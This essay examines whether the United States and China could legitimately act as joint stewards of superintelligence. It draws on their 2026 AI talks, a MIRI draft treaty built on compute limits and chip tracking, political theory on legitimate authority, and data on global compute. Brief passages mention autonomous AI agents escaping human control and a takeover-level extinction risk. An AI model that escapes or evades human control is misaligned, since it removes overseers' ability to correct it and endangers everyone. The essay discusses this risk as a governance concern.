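# Could the United States and China legitimately act as joint stewards of superintelligence?

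## What joint US–China stewardship would involve

Joint stewardship of superintelligence would mean that the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), together control the most powerful AI systems on behalf of everyone else. The idea came closer to official politics in 2026, when the two governments opened talks on AI. President Xi Jinping said at the White House that both countries have a responsibility for the technology, and President Donald Trump announced in November that he and Xi would set guardrails for it together. Neither government has claimed to govern AI for the world, and their officials' language could describe several very different arrangements.

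### Superintelligence, duopoly and stewardship

Researchers mostly reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that nobody has yet built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that outdid every mathematician but could not run a company or plan a military campaign would not qualify. Artificial general intelligence would only match people across every cognitive domain, and Scher and colleagues expect it to come first.

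The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, much more loosely, as a new name for AI of any kind. After the September summit, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI by this name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA, the American state broadcaster, explains SI as what is commonly known as AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it attaches importance to the US position and respects the US phrase (Global Times, *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*), and Chinese official texts still use "artificial intelligence". An agreement about "SI incidents" is therefore an agreement about incidents with AI systems, including those already on sale. It might one day cover a superintelligence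 in the researchers' sense, but as far as the published wording shows, it was not negotiated with that in mind.

In a duopoly over superintelligence, the United States and China would together decide whether anyone builds it, who may use it and on what terms. "Duopoly" describes only their power. Stewardship means controlling something dangerous or valuable on behalf of others, to whom the steward owes duties. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance, for example, may sell the house but may not keep the money. Two states could run a duopoly purely for their own benefit, which would not be stewardship. A single state, a broad coalition or an international body could also be a steward. Proposing joint stewardship means claiming that a duopoly could work as a trust, and that the two powers would have the right to the role as well as the power to carry it out.

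### The talks of 2026

The present talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "as two leading AI powers" the countries needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, for the common welfare of the international community. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

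Before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23–25 September, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In the White House's account of the summit, which Berkowitz summarises, the governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives a nearly identical Chinese account, but it refers to AI rather than superintelligence and places the next round of dialogue in November.

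Both lack detail. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give the other. Two months of preparation settled little, at least in public. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the main American negotiator on the subject, has suggested that the dialogue cover protocols for autonomous AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's ambitions for the summit were smaller. He wrote on the day of the talks that he wanted to leave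 SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*.

Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The speech appears in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

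Nine days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main news about AI from the meeting came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first rule would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might leave that choice to the machine as long as a person had ordered the operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no agreed text to settle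 which version is correct. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for better communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. That does not show that Bessent was wrong, but so far only the US side has reported the understanding.

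Even a firm version would need detail, because an officer who approves whatever the system proposes is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes still listed the session as due on 17 November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later nor The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions it. The Straits Times article does report the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, on 13 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would itself "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' exchange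 towards it. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four claims of rising strength

Officials on both sides have described these modest steps in much larger language. At the White House in September Xi said that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", words that NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* gives in full. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, repeated the pairing of capability and responsibility on 23 October, and Bessent spoke in his New York speech of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". A responsibility to manage AI could mean at least four things:

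- Mutual risk reduction: the United States and China lower the dangers that their AI systems and their rivalry create for each other.
- Open leadership: the two draw up a regime, submit to it themselves and invite other states to join.
- Rules for all: the two make rules that bind every state, whether or not it has agreed to them.
- Exclusive possession: the two alone may hold superintelligence, and may stop anyone else from getting it.

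The claims place increasing burdens on third states (those not party to the agreement). Mutual risk reduction requires nothing of them, and most would benefit if the two strongest AI powers were less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Open leadership may put pressure on third states but leaves them a choice. Rules for all remove that choice, though the same rules could still apply to everyone, including the states that made them. Exclusive possession removes that equality too. A good argument for one claim can therefore be a poor argument for the next, and politicians can use the word "responsibility" without specifying which claim they mean.

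The existing talks amount to an early stage of mutual risk reduction. An exchange of views, a channel for incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions all concern how the two governments act towards each other. None of them limits what either country's companies may build, provides for inspection, or imposes duties on anyone else.

Some of the language is more ambitious. Wang proposed in October that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This would be open leadership if the two states offered the rules to others, but rules for all if they imposed them. Beijing's stated policy suggests open leadership. In late September, Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and added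 that China wants the United Nations to have the central role, Yeni Şafak reports.

On the American side, the closest thing to a claim of joint rule-making is Trump's statement at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that the announcement included no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Guardrails on American and Chinese laboratories alone would still be mutual risk reduction, but extending them to everyone would go further and would be hard to reconcile with Trump's declaration, quoted by VOA, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

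Neither government has claimed superintelligence exclusively for the two countries. Trump did portray them as the only leading players, but he went on to describe a race with one winner, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing whom the newspaper interviewed, interpreted this to mean that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks fit that interpretation. In the interview about military decisions, the Treasury secretary also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

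### The fullest written design

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 describes how the United States and China could govern AI together, which existing diplomacy does not. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the danger that advanced AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. They believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable. They want states to prevent anyone from building one until that problem is solved, which they think could take decades. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

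Scher and colleagues give a practical case for having the United States and China lead the agreement. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A halt must therefore cover every country, and it cannot work without these two. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Other states with significant power or special leverage over AI development might join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number small because an agreement can respond faster when fewer parties must consent to changes.

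The central restriction applies to training, the computation in which an AI system acquires its abilities. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The agreement would set two thresholds:

| Size of training run | Rule under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
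| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal to train, and neither was the strongest model of its day. Scher and colleagues choose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the dangerous capabilities appear. They also expect better algorithms to get more out of the same computation every year, so a system trained at the limit later could be much more capable than one trained at the limit today.

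The draft assumes that the two countries do not trust each other, so each would need to be able to check that the other obeys the limit on training. Verification would rely on tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors that few companies can make. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips through sources such as purchase records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia processor, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On a rough calculation that assumes 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, they would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. A hidden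 cluster of legal size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected, but it would be too slow to be a practical route to the prohibited one. Because better algorithms could get round any limit on computation, the coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states outside the agreement to join once they understand the danger, and propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For states that refuse, they list export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, sanctions, visa bans and, if a state kept pursuing superintelligence, disruption of its project. They acknowledge that the agreement would have drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information through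 inspections and the end of America's technological lead.

This is formally open leadership, since the coalition invites every state to join, but it amounts to rules for all because a state that refuses must still obey or face the consequences. The ban on large training runs would apply to the United States and China as it does to Brazil, and no one would hold a superintelligence, so this is not exclusive possession. The two would still form a duopoly at the outset, because they alone would sit on the agreement's governing body, and the thresholds could change after the agreement came into force.

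Stewardship may thus mean withholding superintelligence as well as holding it, and the duties differ. A steward that holds superintelligence owes others protection from it and a share of its benefits. One that withholds it must above all refrain from building it too, and also owes some answer to those who lose what the technology might have done for them. Withholding looks easier to defend, since the two powers would give up the same technology they deny to others, but they would still keep an advantage. The draft allows people to go on using existing AI systems, so American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while a country without such a model could no longer train one. A council made up of only the United States and China would also decide, at least at first, when superintelligence has become safe enough to build.

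## What makes a claim to stewardship legitimate

If the United States and China formed a council that could stop every other country from training large AI systems, its legitimacy would depend on whether they had the right to use that power. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience or rewarding compliance. The paper is about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, but its definition also fits a council of two.

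### The right to rule

Power does not give a state the right to act as a steward. If another state keeps to a limit on training only because it would otherwise lose access to chips, its obedience shows only that the threat worked. A shared benefit is not enough either. Drivers benefit from a rule about which side of the road to use, but nobody asks whether the rule is legitimate because few drivers care which side it is. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the question of legitimacy arises when people agree they need some institution but disagree about its design. Most governments might want a limit on superintelligence and still disagree about who should set it, how strict it should be, and who should bear the cost.

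Accepting an authority also means being willing to follow its decisions when you disagree with them. A government treats the council as an authority if it would keep to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP even when its own scientists preferred 10^25. If it keeps to the ceiling because its scientists had arrived at the same figure, it has not yet accepted the council's authority.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could be lawful and still leave open whether their stewardship is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane describe a "Pedigree View", on which an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent and in line with international law. They reject this view, partly because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They add that weak states often consent because staying out would harm them too much, as it would with the WTO. The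 second objection applies with some force to the MIRI draft, which backs its invitation to join with export controls and sanctions. A signature given under that pressure might be legally valid, but it would be poor evidence that the signatory thought the council had a right to rule.

Accepted legitimacy, which Buchanan and Keohane call legitimacy in the sociological sense, is the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule. Governments and publics can mistakenly welcome a council that goes on to serve only its members, or distrust one that deserves their support. Their belief still matters, because an institution that relies on cooperation may fail if too few people think it worth supporting.

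An institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People who disagree about what is fair still need institutions, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that insisting on perfect ones would delay progress towards justice. A US–China arrangement might therefore share the benefits of AI less fairly than it should and still have a claim to obedience.

### Owners, trustees and hegemons

An owner may, within the law, use what she owns for her own ends without explaining herself to anyone. American and Chinese companies own chips and models in this way, which gives them control of the technology without any duty to run it for other people. A steward with the same control would have to justify its decisions to the people it serves.

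A trustee is a steward appointed by someone else, such as a judge or the writer of a will, who also sets the terms. The beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaks those terms. The United States and China would be appointing themselves, and no court could remove them. International trusteeship also has an awkward precedent in the League of Nations, which after the First World War placed former German and Ottoman territories under powers such as Britain and France, on the premise that their inhabitants could not yet govern themselves. Anyone who calls the United States and China trustees for humanity should explain why this does not imply a similar judgment about the people of Brazil or India.

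A hegemon is a dominant state whose lead others follow. Ian Clark's *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* stresses consent, rather than the plain domination the word often suggests, and takes the role of the great powers as its model. Consent makes hegemony more respectable but does not make it stewardship, because other states may willingly follow a leader that mainly serves itself if they get enough out of the arrangement.

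### Special rights and special duties

Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society*, which includes the chapter *The Great Powers and International Order* (Bull 1977), gives the classic account of what sets great powers apart. Bull belonged to the English School, whose scholars think that states form a society with shared rules even though no government stands above them. Morris's *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation* sets out the three marks by which Bull identified a great power. It belongs to a club of states comparable in status, it stands in the front rank of military strength, and other states recognise, and its own leaders and people believe, that it has "certain special rights and duties".

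Unlike writers who define a great power by strength alone, Bull also requires recognition, so the state with the world's largest army would not be a great power if no one else thought it had a special role. E-International Relations notes that Bull's great powers hold their position partly "by right", but as managers of international order rather than its rulers. Loke explains in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility* that part of this work is keeping their relations with one another in order, which is all that the US–China talks have attempted so far. The great powers also direct the affairs of international society as a group, and other states may contest their status if they do this badly. Bull added that he was describing what great powers can do and sometimes do, not how they usually behave.

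Leaders of three great powers came to a similar view during the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt at first favoured a "peace by dictation", in which the strongest states would police the world without an international organisation to restrain them. Morris finds that between 1941 and 1944 the American, British and Soviet leaders came, in varying degrees, to think that strength and unity would not be enough, and that smaller states had to recognise their leadership. This change helped to shape the United Nations. The leaders were thinking about what would keep the peace, so the episode suggests that great powers need acceptance but does not show when they deserve it. Bull's account has the same gap, because a society of states could recognise special rights that it ought to refuse.

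Scholars also disagree about how strength leads to responsibility. Kenneth Waltz, who explained international politics mainly by the distribution of power, thought the strongest states take on special tasks because they have a big stake in the system. Other states may find it prudent to go along, but they are not obliged to. Inis Claude thought strength creates a duty. He argued that others hold the great powers responsible for looking after the world because those powers do so much to determine its state.

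*Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues, 2012) argues that strength alone cannot explain why some states take on special responsibilities or why others accept them in that role. It holds that these responsibilities are socially assigned, and that a state's capabilities become influence only when others accept its role. The assignment differs from one field to another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives nuclear and non-nuclear states different obligations. Governments have fought for years over who owes what on climate change. In finance, so much now depends on markets and private firms that it is unclear whether any single state is responsible. It follows that the special standing of the United States and China as nuclear powers would not automatically give them special standing on AI.

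Bukovansky and her co-authors also argue that special responsibilities should fall on those who can do most for the people most vulnerable to a danger, especially where those people depend on their decisions. Stephen Walt, who reviewed the book in 2013, replied that great powers seldom behave like this. He thought the United States and Russia might have cut their nuclear arsenals to save money and steady their relations, regardless of what they felt they owed to others. Walt's objection does not disprove the duty, since people often neglect real duties. But it does make leaders' statements that they accept the responsibility a weaker reason to entrust a great power with other people's interests.

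Loke examines such statements by asking who has the responsibility, to whom they owe it, what it covers and why they have it. She applies these questions to China during the Second World War. Roosevelt wanted China to be one of "Four Policemen" who would keep the post-war peace, and its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, embraced the role. Churchill called it "quite untrue" that China was a world power equal to Britain, the United States or Russia. American support got China into several of the main wartime conferences, but Britain and Russia never fully accepted it as a peer.

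| Loke's question | China in the 1940s | US and Chinese statements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility by whom? | China, at Roosevelt's urging and over Churchill's doubts | The United States and China, by their own account |
| To whom? | The Chinese people, Asia and the wider world | "The international community", according to China's Foreign Ministry |
| For what? | A fairer post-war order, independence in Asia and a voice for weak nations | Developing and managing AI "for good", in Xi's words |
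| Why? | China's civilisation and its historic place in Asia | Their capability and their lead in AI |

The wartime claim had an outside sponsor and a fairly specific programme. At the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, which planned the United Nations, Chinese diplomats wanted disputes settled according to law and justice so that the new body would not serve power politics. The statements of 2026 are vaguer, and the international community they mention has not assigned the role to anyone.

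### Raz's test: would others do better by obeying?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to another's. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, returns to an answer that he called the service conception, because on this view an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

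1. People would act better on the reasons they already have if they followed the authority than if they did not (the normal justification condition).
2. On the matter in question, it is more important to get things right than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
3. The authority arrives at its commands by trying to weigh the reasons that apply to those people (the dependence condition).

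A legitimate authority's command replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. For example, a patient who accepts her doctor's authority over a dose takes what the doctor prescribes instead of weighing the prescription against her own guess.

Suppose a US–China council forbids large training runs and Kenya has to decide whether to comply. Raz wrote about persons, so the reasons that matter here are presumably those of the Kenyan people, who want both protection from uncontrollable systems and the benefits AI could bring to their hospitals and farms. The council might meet the normal justification condition if it had test results from the leading laboratories that Kenya's regulators lacked. It might also meet the independence condition, because avoiding a catastrophe matters more than making every choice at home. Its case would be much weaker if it tried to decide how Kenyan schools may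 use AI. The dependence condition would be harder to meet, because the council's members would have to weigh Kenya's interests when they set the limit. A limit designed to protect the American lead that Bessent wants to keep would fail that condition, even if it happened to make Kenyans safer.

Kirby asks whether Raz also needs a fourth condition, that people reliably believe the authority meets the other three. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable". If the council's evidence were secret, Kenya could not reliably tell a good rule from a self-serving one. But requiring actual belief would free any unconvinced government from the council's authority, however good the evidence. Kirby finds support for both readings in Raz's work and concludes that Raz must choose between them. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani argues that meeting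 the normal justification condition gives people only reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, not knowledge that it is.

Other critics think Raz left out what matters most. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for giving them authority. A woman might manage her savings better by following a clever neighbour's instructions, but that would not entitle the neighbour to give her orders or to complain when she ignored them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that good results cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. For Raz, consent plays only a small part, tipping the balance when an authority has almost earned its position in other ways. He later considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply the bond between rulers and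 ruled that his critics found missing. The United States and China have no obvious bond of either kind with Kenya. Raz's test compares obeying an authority with relying on one's own judgment, so the two powers could pass it even if Kenya would do better still under a wider international body.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard for institutions

Buchanan and Keohane do make that comparison. They look for a standard that people could accept while still disagreeing about justice. They presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though a few of these may stay out without destroying its standing. They then add three criteria:

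- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something valuable that people could not get without it, and no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly more.
- Integrity: its conduct does not depart badly from its own procedures and aims.

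Integrity is easiest to understand through institutions that lacked it. In the 1990s the United Nations let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. The International Monetary Fund, a closer parallel, repeatedly relaxed its lending conditions that decade for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A US–China council would have the same fault if it punished one country for a hidden cluster of chips but overlooked the same violation by an ally.

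An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these criteria. In extraordinary circumstances it may miss one or two and still be legitimate, but only if no better institution is available, the world would be in a grim state without it, and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. Supporters of a US–China council would probably rely on this exception, arguing that the world would risk extinction without the council. They would then have to show that the fault was temporary, perhaps by committing the council to a date for admitting other members.

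Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it doesn't. It also matters who can penalize it. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which gave the people affected by its rules no assurance that it would consider their interests. A US–China council could have the same problem if American and Chinese inspectors monitored each other strictly but nobody else could hold either government to account.

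Outsiders must also be able to challenge the institution's aims and the standards by which others judge it, so the institution must publish its reasons for important decisions and enough information for critics to test them. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders who cannot get this information to someone buying a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Such a buyer may reasonably assume the worst. An AI council would have some good reasons for secrecy, because details of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a strong presumption that such reasons can sometimes outweigh. On that basis, the council could withhold the technical details, but it could hardly withhold its grounds for declaring that superintelligence had become safe to build.

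Their standard has limits when applied to superintelligence. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that generally do not use coercion and that need states' consent for their major actions. A council that met all their criteria would still not have shown that it could rightly disrupt another country's AI project, as the MIRI draft allows. They also leave open how unfairly an institution may treat its weaker members before it loses legitimacy, and they don't discuss how to choose its leading states. Beijing would have reason to object to the weight they give to democracies, since they hold that the consent of an undemocratic government that systematically violates rights cannot confer legitimacy.

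Their reliance on later correction also suits superintelligence poorly. Governments can revise a bad trade rule, but they might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Because a right to complain afterwards might be useless, other states would need a say before the council took such a step.

### Two swimmers and a crowd

Suppose a ferry capsizes and leaves a hundred people in the water. Only two people on the shore can swim, and no other help is near. Most of us would say that they have a duty to save as many as they can, at least if the risk to themselves is modest, and that they should not get in each other's way.

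Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and no one else is acting. The swimmers still have a duty to help. Most people already accept a general duty to save lives when it takes only a modest sacrifice, and the swimmers' ability only determines who has to carry it out. But if the crowd asks for more, the warning applies, and the swimmers do not have to spend the rest of their lives as lifeguards just because nobody else in the village can do the job.

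During the rescue the swimmers may give some orders. If one of them tells a panicking man to let go of her neck and hold the rope, she would have authority over him under Raz's test, because he will do better by obeying her than by trusting his own judgment. That authority depends on his need and on her knowing how to rescue him, and it ends when he reaches the shore. Being a strong swimmer does not give her a general right to command the crowd. If a passenger knows the currents better, the swimmers ought to listen to him about the route.

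The next morning the swimmers announce that only they may enter the lake and that nobody else may learn to swim. The rescue gives them no right to do this. The crowd depended on them because nobody else could swim, and their ban would keep everyone dependent for good.

A defender of the two powers could reply that swimming lessons are harmless, whereas each new builder of superintelligence might endanger everyone. If a weak dam held back the lake, and every extra swimmer made it slightly more likely to burst and flood the valley, the villagers would have a good reason to restrict swimming. But the two swimmers add to that danger like anybody else. They would have to stay out of the water too, or explain why the village needs any swimmers at all and why it should be these two.

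How the ferry capsized also matters. If the swimmers had swamped it while racing their speedboats, they would owe the passengers more and would be poor candidates to judge safety on the lake alone. AI is closer to this version, because American and Chinese companies are building the systems whose dangers their governments would manage.

Anyone who offers a ground for joint stewardship, whether it is capability, experience or a claim to represent humanity, therefore needs to say how much it supports:

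- Does it support a duty? If so, to whom do the United States and China owe it, and what must they do or stop doing?
- Does it support a right to lead states that remain free to decline?
- Does it support a right to bind states that have not agreed, and who could then hold the two powers to account?
- Does it support a right to exclude others from superintelligence while the two powers keep it for themselves?

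## The argument from capability and computing power

When Xi said that the United States and China have both the capability and the responsibility to manage AI, he did not explain how the one leads to the other. This argument would connect them:

1. Only the United States and China can build superintelligence soon.
2. Only they can stop anyone from building it.
3. Whoever alone can manage a danger should manage it.
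4. The United States and China should therefore be the stewards of superintelligence.

"Superintelligence" here means what researchers mean by it, which is narrower than the Trump administration's usage. The argument does not depend on either government having good intentions, which makes it attractive to anyone who doubts those intentions. Much of it also concerns things researchers can count, such as chips, factories and models.

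### Who could build superintelligence

AI systems get their abilities from algorithms, data and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run them). Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are expensive physical goods that somebody has to make and ship. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a US think tank, calls compute the most governable of the three.

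The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker ones.

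All estimates of China's computing power are rough. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of all Chinese compute, but the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. On ChinaTalk in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents and China about one million, a far wider gap than Epoch's seven to one. His Chinese figure seems to cover only chips designed in China, which may explain part of the difference. He added that Chinese companies could use almost another million by renting time in data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. The US government moved to cap such rentals in November, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that they supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

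By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the world's compute is in neither country, which is more than is in China. But a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company or serve a Chinese one, so this share does not make the rest of the world a stronger competitor than China. Ownership is more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

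China does much better when researchers count models. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean science ministry count of 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. The two countries' lead over everyone else is even wider among frontier models. Using Epoch's database, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train them.

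The best Chinese models are also close to the best American ones, at least by some measures. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, based on scores from Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers, without any fixed standard of quality. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Models whose answers people like almost equally may still differ greatly in harder work. A joint US–UK assessment cited by Heffernan found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, significantly behind the newest American systems in cyber capabilities.

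Heffernan also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the overall American lead is about six and a half months. The institute calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, China's position depends partly on access to American models, and better security at American laboratories could weaken that position.

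These figures show the United States ahead of China. If capability alone qualified a state for stewardship, the United States would have a much stronger claim, and it is not obvious why it should share the role. The better argument for including China is that, if left out, it could soon build whatever the United States had decided not to build, since it is six months behind.

It is harder to say whether only these two countries could build superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute it would take. Japan's Noetra project, a consortium developing AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to Brookings. Even if each chip ran only at the speed assumed earlier for the H100, an older and weaker model, the cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in less than three months. Japan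 might be able to build superintelligence soon if about that much compute and a few new ideas are enough, but it has no prospect of doing so if a thousand times as much compute is needed. It is therefore reasonable to guess that only the United States and China can build superintelligence in the next few years, but the guess gets weaker the further ahead one looks.

The models and most of the compute also belong to companies, so a government can use this capability only as far as it can control those companies. Brookings describes a test of that control in June 2026, when a US export-control directive required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Washington could evidently take a model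 off the market, though not for foreign nationals alone. A steward would also have to supervise what every American laboratory trains in private, and this episode does not show that Washington could do that.

### Where the chips come from

The United States and China can't make leading AI chips without help from other countries, so they can't decide by themselves who gets them. Making a leading chip involves several countries, and some of the hardest steps take place outside both the United States and China.

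An AI chip usually starts with an American design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. To turn the design into a chip, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is their most important maker. One common type, the immersion machine, shines its light through a film of water to print finer lines. China imported about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, almost two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports, according to ChinaTalk.

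China's future capability may depend on whether those sales continue. Brown's research suggests that at the present rate of imports, China could come close to matching US production of AI chips within a decade, or even match it. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the same think tank projects that if the exports stopped now, China would be making about one hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Both projections come from people who want to restrict the exports, and they may underestimate how quickly Chinese engineers could learn to build the machines. Even so, the Dutch government's decisions could help determine whether there are two leading AI powers in ten years or only one.

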